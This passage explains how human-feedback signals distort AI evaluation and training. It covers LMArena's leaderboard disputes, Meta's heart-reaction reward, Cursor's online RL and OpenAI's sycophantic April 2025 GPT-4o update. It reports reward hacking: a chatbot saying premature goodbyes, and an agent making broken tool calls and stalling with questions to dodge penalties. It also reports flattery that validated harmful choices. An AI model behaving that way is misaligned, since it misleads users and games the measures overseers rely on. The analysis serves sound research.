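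Chance gives a rating based on n votes a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes, if opponents are evenly matched and ties are ignored. The table uses that figure and assumes normally distributed errors. The last two columns assume instead that the versions really differ in their appeal to voters, with an invented standard deviation of 30 points.

| Versions tested | Expected rise if all are equal | Expected rise if they really differ | Part of that rise due to luck |
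|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 17 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 47 | 2 |
| 27 | 13 | 61 | 3 |
| 50 | 14 | 69 | 3 |

When the versions differ, testing many of them produces a large gain, and nearly all of it reflects voters' real preference for the chosen version.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the live site. They submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice, and the two copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. By the formula above, the higher-rated version would win about 55% of comparisons with the other.

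### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of the paper's findings, including how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect, and their paper gives a rise of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread between versions arbitrarily, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

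LMArena's figure is close to the 14 points in the table, and would be closer if ties were counted, so it is probably about right for the gain from luck alone. The paper's larger figures require real differences between versions. If the versions' scores are normally distributed, a gain of 100 points from 10 versions implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies 27. The second is at least plausible, since the two versions the researchers tested differed by 38 points. But LMArena also has a good answer to this, which is that a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

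But this answer assumes the developer releases the model it tested. LMArena is right that new votes average out luck, but they can't correct the score of a model that nobody else can use. Luck also can't explain a drop of thirty places. In Meta's case, selecting among 27 versions probably mattered less than tuning a separate model for the site's voters.

LMArena's remedy for luck is also a little weak. If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. But if luck added 11 points to a score based on 3,000 votes, and those votes still count, 2,000 new unbiased votes would reduce the excess only to 6.6 points.

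LMArena and the researchers mostly agree about the facts on the identical models. LMArena correctly says that the ratings of 1069 and 1052 fall within each other's margins of error, which were around 20 points. The researchers argue that a developer who may choose between two such scores will choose the higher one.

LMArena and Singh and colleagues disagree more sharply about whether all developers had the same opportunity to test several versions. LMArena says its testing policy has been public since March 2024, any developer may submit as many versions as the site can handle, and it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories in their sample and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena then promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test several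 versions. The promise suggests that the earlier wording was not clear enough, though it doesn't show that LMArena favoured anyone on purpose.

### Who gets the prompts

Every comparison also gives a developer a real user's prompt. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of comparisons. The highest rate for any model from Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever built them, to make the site more pleasant to use.

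LMArena also accused the researchers of undercounting open models by putting them at 8.8% of the total, when its own figure was 40.9%. Most of that dispute is about definitions. The paper's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for models with downloadable weights gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Access to the prompts is valuable because some of them repeat. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data. They measured its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

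| Share of training data from LMArena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena correctly replies that no human voted in this experiment, so it can't show a gain of that size on the real leaderboard. Rankings on Arena-Hard correlate closely with LMArena's across ordinary models, but the correlation may not hold for a model trained to do well on that kind of prompt. The experiment is better evidence for the narrower claim that training on the site's data can greatly improve results on the site's prompts without improving general knowledge.

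Retiring models can also distort the rankings. The researchers found that LMArena had practically stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, though it listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model that is good at Russian can't gain from this shift. In a simulation with four models, withdrawing one halfway through such a shift changed the order of all four. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

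### Removing length and formatting from the score

LMArena already had a partial defence against responses like the experimental Maverick's. Its researchers introduced style control in August 2024. The ordinary rating depends only on which model won, but style control adds the visible differences between the two responses to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that A wins = skill of A − skill of B + w₁ × difference in length + w₂ × difference in headings + w₃ × difference in lists + w₄ × difference in bold text

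The calculation estimates the skills and the weights together from the same votes, then ranks models by skill alone. Suppose models A and B would tie if their responses looked alike, but A always writes more, and the extra length adds 0.3 to its log-odds of winning. A then wins 57% of the votes, and its ordinary rating is about 52 points higher than B's. With style control, the two models have the same rating.

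Length mattered far more than the other three features. When LMArena first applied the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

The experimental Maverick moved much less, from second place to fifth. Either most of its appeal came from something other than style, which is hard to reconcile with the released version's 32nd place, or the adjustment missed the parts of its style that mattered to voters. The adjustment's four features did not include emojis, enthusiasm, flattery or a confident tone, so a developer can in principle tune a model for any of these without the adjustment penalizing it.

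Style control can also remove too much. A longer response sometimes wins because it contains a step the shorter one left out, and the formula can't separate that step from padding. The weights are averages over all users and prompts, so a detailed proof and a rambling reply to a greeting get the same correction. It makes sense to look at the rankings with and without style control, and to be suspicious of a model that does well on only one.

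### Automatic judges like length too

Many developers use automatic benchmarks between rounds of human testing because they cost much less. AlpacaEval, one of the best known, has a language model choose between a candidate's response and a reference model's response to each of 805 instructions. Its early rankings strongly favored longer responses. Yann Dubois and colleagues, who developed a correction in 2024, tested a GPT-4 model against its own ordinary responses, changing only whether they told it to be concise or verbose. Its win rate was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when verbose.

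Their correction resembles style control. They fit a formula that predicts the judge's choices partly from the difference in length, then use it to calculate what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal. With this correction, the same two instructions gave win rates of 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This is reassuring about length, but a high correlation can't reveal any bias that the automatic judge shares with Arena's voters.

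### Arena in 2026

Arena still runs the public votes and had collected more than 10 million of them by June 2026. In September 2025 it also began selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers it works with. In January 2026 it announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion (LMArena, 2026). Its annualised revenue reached $100 million by June, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), though customers pay for what they use and have not committed to recurring payments.

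Testing before release is now a normal part of development. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on the site under the code name "summit". Such tests give developers useful feedback from people who don't work for them. But Arena earns its money from companies that it ranks, and those companies can keep adjusting a model until the site's voters like it. Nobody has shown that paying customers get better public ranks. Still, a developer that trains on votes is optimising against a proxy, and the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured with a gold model could happen here without anything to reveal it.

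A high rank on LMArena is good evidence that the site's visitors tend to prefer that model's responses when comparing two side by side. Those visitors are not a representative sample of the public. Singh and colleagues describe them as leaning towards developers, and one released set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out most work on long documents.

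Voters may not check the facts either. Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, but it sells expert labelling and so benefits if unpaid voters look unreliable. Arena itself has published better evidence that popularity isn't enough, from a test of whether models challenge questions based on nonsense. The share of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91% across more than 80 models.

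A gap of 10 or 20 points is too small to matter to someone choosing a model. The first thing to check is whether the ranked version is the one that was released. A company that wants a model to summarise long contracts would learn more by testing two or three models on fifty of its own contracts and having its lawyers read the results.

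## Meta AI: training on users' heart reactions

People who vote on LMArena are usually there to compare models, but a company with its own chatbot can also learn from people who use it for their own purposes. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its Meta AI chatbot to get more heart emojis from users.

Meta already had annotators, but Han and colleagues argue that people who follow a company's guidelines may not share its users' priorities. Users also know what they wanted when they wrote a prompt. However, annotators have to choose between two responses, whereas users see only one and usually don't rate it.

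### Why hearts

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a response to leave a reaction. The researchers considered hearts, thumbs up and thumbs down. They wanted a signal that was clearly positive or negative, common enough to train on, and linked to long-term satisfaction. Users left hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, but Meta AI has enough traffic to make that workable.

To check whether reactions were linked to satisfaction, the researchers compared new users' first-day reactions with whether those users were still active in their second week. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of responses with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase for thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and for thumbs down with 7% lower odds. If 20% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds would raise that share to about 21%.

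This is weak support for training on hearts. A ten-point difference is very large when the average is a tenth of a point, so the estimate depends on unusually enthusiastic users. The researchers controlled for factors such as the number of first-day prompts, but a cheerful person who likes the product may both leave hearts and come back, so persuading someone else to leave a heart wouldn't necessarily make them return.

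### A model that predicts hearts

The training set for the reward model contained one million responses, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. At the natural rate, about 1,000 of them would have had hearts. The researchers raised the share to 10%, or 100,000 hearts, which is roughly what users would leave on 100 million messages. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict the probability p of a heart. The loss was −ln p for a response with a heart and −ln(1 − p) for one without. Hearts were 100 times as common in this set as in real use, so the scores are far too high as probabilities, but they are still useful for comparing responses.

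Unlike the two responses in a preference pair, the responses with and without hearts came from different conversations, with different users in different moods. On new conversations, the model scored a response with a heart above a response without one about 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from detecting grateful users, which doesn't help in choosing between two responses to the same user.

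To test the effect of unpaired data, Han and colleagues kept only one response from each pair in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. Accuracy fell by only about 3%. But annotators had labelled those responses by comparing two answers to the same prompt, so the labels were much less noisy than heart reactions.

In a more convincing test, ten versions of Meta's chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, answered the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average score from the heart model had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions when Meta tried that version on users. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still high. The researchers conclude that Meta can use the score to block bad releases, provided it also checks helpfulness, factuality and safety.

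Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), another team at Meta, found in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* that a score like this can fail on later models. They trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return within six hours, then combined its output with other information, including whether the new model was in a higher or lower capability tier than the current one. The combined score had a correlation of 0.961 with changes in engagement on past experiments, some of which they had used to develop the score.

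They then froze the method and applied it to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, 68 of which showed a significant change. The classifier alone made 72 confident predictions, of which 24 were right and 31 pointed in the wrong direction. The combined score made 75, of which 58 were right and none pointed in the wrong direction. All 31 wrong-direction predictions came from comparing models in different tiers. Within a tier, the extra information brought no clear improvement. A heart model that has worked on ten versions of a chatbot could therefore fail on the first much more capable version.

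### Three weights

Han and colleagues started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts, each with its own set of prompts. They trained it by rejection sampling, with four responses per prompt and a KL penalty. The three runs differed only in the weight on hearts, with helpfulness weighted at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in each.

Meta then randomly assigned users to the three resulting models and collected at least a million prompts for each. The first, fourth and last rows below come from counts or scores the researchers published separately from the A/B test's headline figures.

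| | Baseline (weight 0) | Moderate (weight 0.1) | Aggressive (weight 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the heart model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Responses that received a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Rise in hearts over the baseline | – | 9.7% | 28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version received 280 more hearts per million responses than the baseline, but still only about one response in 780 got a heart. The heart model's scores rose by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than the number of hearts did, though both predictions fall within the margins of error.

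The heart-trained versions wrote more cheerfully and used more exclamation marks, but response length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The researchers found that the heart model was poor at distinguishing true responses from false ones, and they considered it useful mainly for tone.

### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is saying goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The label is the same whether the user liked the goodbye itself or the conversation before it. The reward model therefore learned to give goodbyes higher scores, and the policy learned to write them.

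In one example, a high-scoring response to a user's greeting said that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in this version, because the moderate one didn't repeat itself. But the moderate version seems to have learned the same habit in a milder form. It said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, and both heart-trained versions ended their responses with about half as many follow-up questions.

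A policy that has said goodbye once may also be more likely to say it again, because policies copy the style of earlier turns. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's work on chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers removed all emojis from the text that their reward model scored, yet the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training.

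But the more frequent use of "bye" explains little of the 28% rise in hearts. If messages containing "bye" get a heart 0.2% of the time and other messages 0.1%, raising the share of "bye" messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the rise must have come from the warmer tone, from other ways of closing a conversation, or from the way Meta counted. The test measured hearts per message, so if a user leaves one heart in a ten-message conversation, and a more abrupt chatbot ends it after eight, the rate rises by 25% even though the number of hearts is the same.

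### How far the results hold up

Han and colleagues calculated statistical significance as though every prompt were independent. But some people leave many hearts and most leave none, so a million prompts from a smaller number of users contain less information than a million from different people. If the true variance is 17% higher than the researchers assumed, the moderate version's result (p = 0.034) is no longer significant at the usual 0.05 level. With ten prompts per user, a correlation of 0.02 between one user's reactions would raise the variance that much. The aggressive version's result would remain significant even if the variance were almost nine times as high as assumed.

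The paper's introduction claims up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the aggressive version, which achieved the 28%, also had the largest drop in helpfulness. The researchers report drops of 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but percentages mean little when a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a better idea of the size. A response that scores 0.25 lower than another, the aggressive version's average loss, would lose to it about 56% of the time, compared with 52% for the moderate version's loss of 0.07.

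Safety also got worse. On prompts designed to provoke unsafe responses, the violation rate rose from 11.4% to 12.8% for the moderate version and 12.7% for the aggressive one. Users rarely leave a heart on a refusal, so the heart model sometimes penalised refusals that Meta wanted. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward instead.

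### Choosing the weight by trial

Han and colleagues preferred the moderate weight, 0.1, because it brought more hearts with a small loss of helpfulness. They chose it by trying two weights, comparing the results and reading the responses, not by using a formula. They recommend such trials as a practical way to limit over-optimisation. Each trial takes a lot of compute, since a training run took one to two days on 256 H100 GPUs.

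Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced helpfulness slightly more per extra heart than the first increase, to 0.1, but this comparison is uncertain because the gain in hearts at 0.1 could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 19%. Safety violations had already risen by the full amount at 0.1, so the moderate weight was no safer than the higher one. An untested weight of 0.05 might have been better, or might have had no measurable effect.

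For future work, the researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when the response also has a high helpfulness score. With a hypothetical minimum of 1.0, a useful answer that scores 1.5 would qualify, but a premature goodbye that scores 0.2 would not, however many hearts it might attract. A goodbye to someone who is leaving could still qualify. The rule addresses a weakness in the original set-up, where each reward model had its own prompts, so the helpfulness model did not check responses to the heart prompts. Meta would still have to choose the minimum by trial and error, and the rule works only if the helpfulness model gives bad goodbyes low scores.

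### Signals from other products

Nie and colleagues also tried predicting hearts, along with thumbs up, thumbs down, written feedback and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They kept only thumbs up and continuation, and used them just to help select responses for rejection sampling. Annotators' preferences remained the main reward because the team could control their quality.

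The researchers concluded that models of user signals were unsuitable as direct rewards in online reinforcement learning. Users tended to ignore an early clarifying question and give a thumbs up to the final answer, so the model favoured long answers over questions. Thumbs up also clustered around thanks and good-nights, a pattern the researchers connect with the flattery that appeared in ChatGPT. Some kinds of conversation had a higher share of positive reactions than others, so a model could predict reactions from the kind of conversation without assessing the response.

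Annotators' preferences did not prevent over-optimisation either. The reward model scored version 12 of the character chatbot above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. In the A/B test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team has since tried to keep win rates measured by the reward model below 65%. Live traffic was more useful as a source of prompts. Training on prompts from conversations with the latest model, instead of older versions, raised engagement among active users by 10.6%.

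Li and colleagues warn that more engagement, by their own measure, isn't necessarily good for users. Someone may return within six hours because the first answer was useful or because it wasn't.

Coding tools get more frequent feedback. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the code editor Cursor trains a model that suggests edits on users' decisions to accept or reject them. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) extends the approach to Cursor's coding agent. According to a summary by daily.dev, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

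The summary also reports that Cursor's agent learned to hack its reward, despite more plentiful feedback. It made broken tool calls that avoided negative rewards, and asked unnecessary questions to put off making an edit. Cursor's training increased the number of questions, which Meta's heart training had reduced.

The clearest case for using reactions directly, without a learned reward model, comes from the short-video app Kuaishou. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the app's video recommendation system. The direct reward depended mainly on how long a person watched a video compared with other videos of similar length in their history, and explicit dislikes counted against a video.

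In A/B tests, direct signals narrowly beat a learned reward model at increasing time spent in the app. They raised it by 0.299% over the previous system in the main app, compared with 0.269% for the reward model, and by 0.213% in a lighter version, compared with 0.163%. But each method mostly improved what its reward measured, and the reward model did much better on other reactions in the main app, raising likes by 6.6% and comments by 15.5%, compared with 2.4% and 0.9% for direct signals.

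Even this win may well not carry over to conversation. Every video that someone opens produces a viewing time, but only about 1 in 1,000 chatbot messages gets a heart. Kuaishou's system chooses among videos that other people have made and can't alter them to improve its score, whereas a language model writes its own responses and can add whatever the reward favours, such as a goodbye. A chatbot's developer also usually needs a learned model to score new responses during training, because no user has reacted to them yet. Finally, time spent suits entertainment better than chatbots as a measure, because a long conversation may mean that the user still hasn't got an answer.

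## ChatGPT, April 2025: the update that flattered users

Meta tried its heart reward on a sample of users before choosing how much weight to give it. OpenAI built a similar reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In April 2025 it included this reward in an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising trivial messages and bad decisions. In one, it congratulated a person who said they had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) because this was the quickest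 way to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a short note published on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It published a longer account on 2 May.

OpenAI often develops small changes separately, tests each one, and then combines them into a single model. This update combined changes to how feedback was used, to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and to the freshness of the data, among others. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

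An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest response 0.30 higher than a flattering one, and the starting model is equally likely to write either. One change shifts the gap by 0.20 towards flattery and another shifts it by 0.15. With β at 0.1, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective behaves like this:

| Changes included | Honest response's lead | Share of flattering responses |
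|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 | 5% |
| First only | 0.10 | 27% |
| Second only | 0.15 | 18% |
| Both | −0.05 | 62% |

One change alone adds 22 points of flattery and the other adds 13, but together they add 57. A team therefore has to test changes together as well as separately. OpenAI tested the combined model, but none of its tests measured flattery.

OpenAI knew that it had added the thumbs reward, which tests it had run and what its testers had told it, but it was much less sure what had caused the sycophancy. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI did not report in either account that it had retrained the model without the thumbs reward, which would be the obvious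 test. The popular summary that thumbs-up data caused the problem is therefore stronger than OpenAI's own explanation.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the policy over-optimised against it. He argues that reinforcement learning with several rewards will always optimise the simplest one. "Always" is probably too strong, but praise is easier for a reward model to detect than good advice.

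### Four checks and a launch

The table sets out what OpenAI had in front of it before the launch.

| Check | What it measured | Result | Why it could miss flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | None specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported | A flattered user need not be malicious |
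| Expert testers | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's rules | Some said it felt slightly off | They worried more about tone and style, and did not name sycophancy |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it | People may like being flattered |

The A/B test was not independent of the training either, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users both to train the model and to help decide whether it was better. The ratings could easily have improved even if the answers had got worse.

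OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance. None of this had become part of the launch process. OpenAI also admits that it had not focused on how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

So the company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because some testers felt uneasy about it. It launched the update because users in the test had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision. Lambert has some sympathy, since he estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and researchers learn to trust measurements over hunches. But hundreds of measurements can't show whether a model flatters users if none of them tests for it.

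The team might have been able to check the hunch in a day or two. They could have asked each uneasy tester for the responses that bothered them, written fifty similar prompts in which the user has a false belief or a bad plan, and compared how the old and new models responded.

Some respected people in the field told Lambert they thought the flattery was intentional and that OpenAI reversed it only because of the backlash. He disagrees, and reports that the people who train model behaviour at the leading laboratories are not thinking about user retention. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin has claimed that developers deliberately trained models to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest descriptions of their personalities. Both accounts could be partly right, since a company can want a more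 agreeable model and still get far more agreement than it intended.

OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

- It would treat personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add evaluations for sycophancy.
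- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

OpenAI's promise about evaluations is the easiest to verify, because the company published sycophancy results when it launched GPT-5 that August. It also offered a choice of preset personalities, as the April note had promised. A reward for one of those personalities later caused a separate problem. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI now holds back a launch when testers have doubts, since companies seldom announce the versions they reject.

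### Why people's choices can reward agreement

Researchers had described the underlying problem well before the update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user questioned its answer and asked "Are you sure?" The assistants' accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

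Sharma and colleagues tested whether human preferences encouraged this. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, then predicted the annotators' choices from those features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, though, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

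They also collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote truthful and sycophantic responses to each. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

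Yet optimising against this reward model did not always make responses more sycophantic. Of the three kinds of sycophancy the researchers measured, best-of-n sampling reduced two, while two increased during reinforcement learning.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how both can happen. Take a prompt in which the user is mistaken, and let p be the starting model's probability of agreeing. Let m₁ be the average of e^(score/β) over its agreeing responses, and m₀ the same average over its corrections. For the best policy,

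probability of agreeing = p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

Training therefore increases agreement exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Suppose agreeing responses always score 0.5 higher and β is 1. A model that starts out agreeing 20% of the time ends at 29%, while one that starts at 1% ends at only 1.6%. The increase is small for a model that already gives the right answer almost every time.

The result depends on more than the average score. Suppose every correction scores 1, nine in ten agreeing responses score 0, and the tenth, which is unusually persuasive, scores 3. Corrections average 1 and agreeing responses average 0.3. Training makes agreement less common when β is 2 but more common when β is 1, because the exponential then gives so much weight to the few high scores. A reward model that looks safe in a gentle training run can therefore cause problems in a stronger one.

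Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to questions and tested public reward models on them. For each prompt, they scored 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling then increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The overall effect depends on the mix of prompts, which may be why Sharma's results were mixed.

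Their proposed remedy subtracts points whenever a response agrees with a false claim. They prove that the right penalty stops the increase while changing the trained policy as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The penalty also requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit that detector's mistakes.

### Who judges, and at what stage

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the responses, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that match it. Lambert quotes John Schulman, who worked on the over-optimisation experiment with Gao, making much the same point. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are the extreme case, because users are always rating responses to their own prompts.

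Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta offer some evidence in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used a language model to grade how much each response agreed with the user, and whether the user was right. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed more with the user than the other response did, minus how often it agreed less.

| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Wrong moral or interpersonal claims |
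|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Overall, the preference for agreement was weak, and the two responses were most often equally agreeable. Much of that preference was also justified, because many of the users' claims were correct. The large figure for Chatbot Arena, where users judge responses to their own prompts, fits the conjecture, but it isn't a proper test because the datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions and models.

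Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, doubt that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 after each stage of training. By the end of SFT, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

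This is a good reason to clean the SFT examples as well as the preference pairs. It doesn't rule out the thumbs reward as a cause, because all three models used DPO or a related method for preference training and none learned from a stream of users' reactions. But it makes OpenAI's list of possible causes more plausible, since fresher data could also have made GPT-4o more agreeable.

Replacing people with a model judge does not necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than models trained against rubrics that suppressed those values. However, the researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, and values chosen at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

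### What flattery does to the person who receives it

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested whether flattery changes what people intend to do, which would make it more than an annoyance.

The researchers first asked 11 leading models for advice. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average across 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In one example, a person asked whether it was wrong to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. GPT-4o answered no and praised the person's intention to clean up.

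The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be the average of the figures for three datasets (48, 51 and 47). It should probably be read as percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design, and a relative increase can't be calculated from zero. The rates for the other two datasets leave out the majority of responses, which took no clear side.

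Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them wrong, and read a response that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Participants rated themselves on scales from 1 to 7, and the table compares those who received sycophantic responses with those who did not.

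| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with tone varied | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received affirmation. Telling people the advice came from an AI made them trust it less, but it still influenced them.

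The comparison has no neutral condition, so it can't show how much of each gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. The researchers tried neutral responses, but people often took them as approval. In the live chats, nobody had established that the participants were in the wrong, and some may have been right not to apologise. The study also measured only what people said they would do after one conversation. Even so, the effect went in the same direction in all three experiments, including the one closest to real use.

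Participants preferred the responses that had this effect. They rated sycophantic responses 9–15% higher in quality, and in two experiments they said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. They often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair".

This is a serious problem for any team that relies on satisfaction metrics. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is sensible if users tire of flattery, and Shapira and colleagues cite research suggesting that assistants which rarely challenge mistakes seem less trustworthy. But if people return to a chatbot because it takes their side, measuring retention will still reward flattery, only more slowly. A better measure would include the judgement of someone other than the flattered user, such as a reader who assesses whether the advice was fair to both people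 in a dispute. A team could also ask users weeks later how the advice had turned out, though few would probably answer.

### GPT-5 and the users who wanted GPT-4o back

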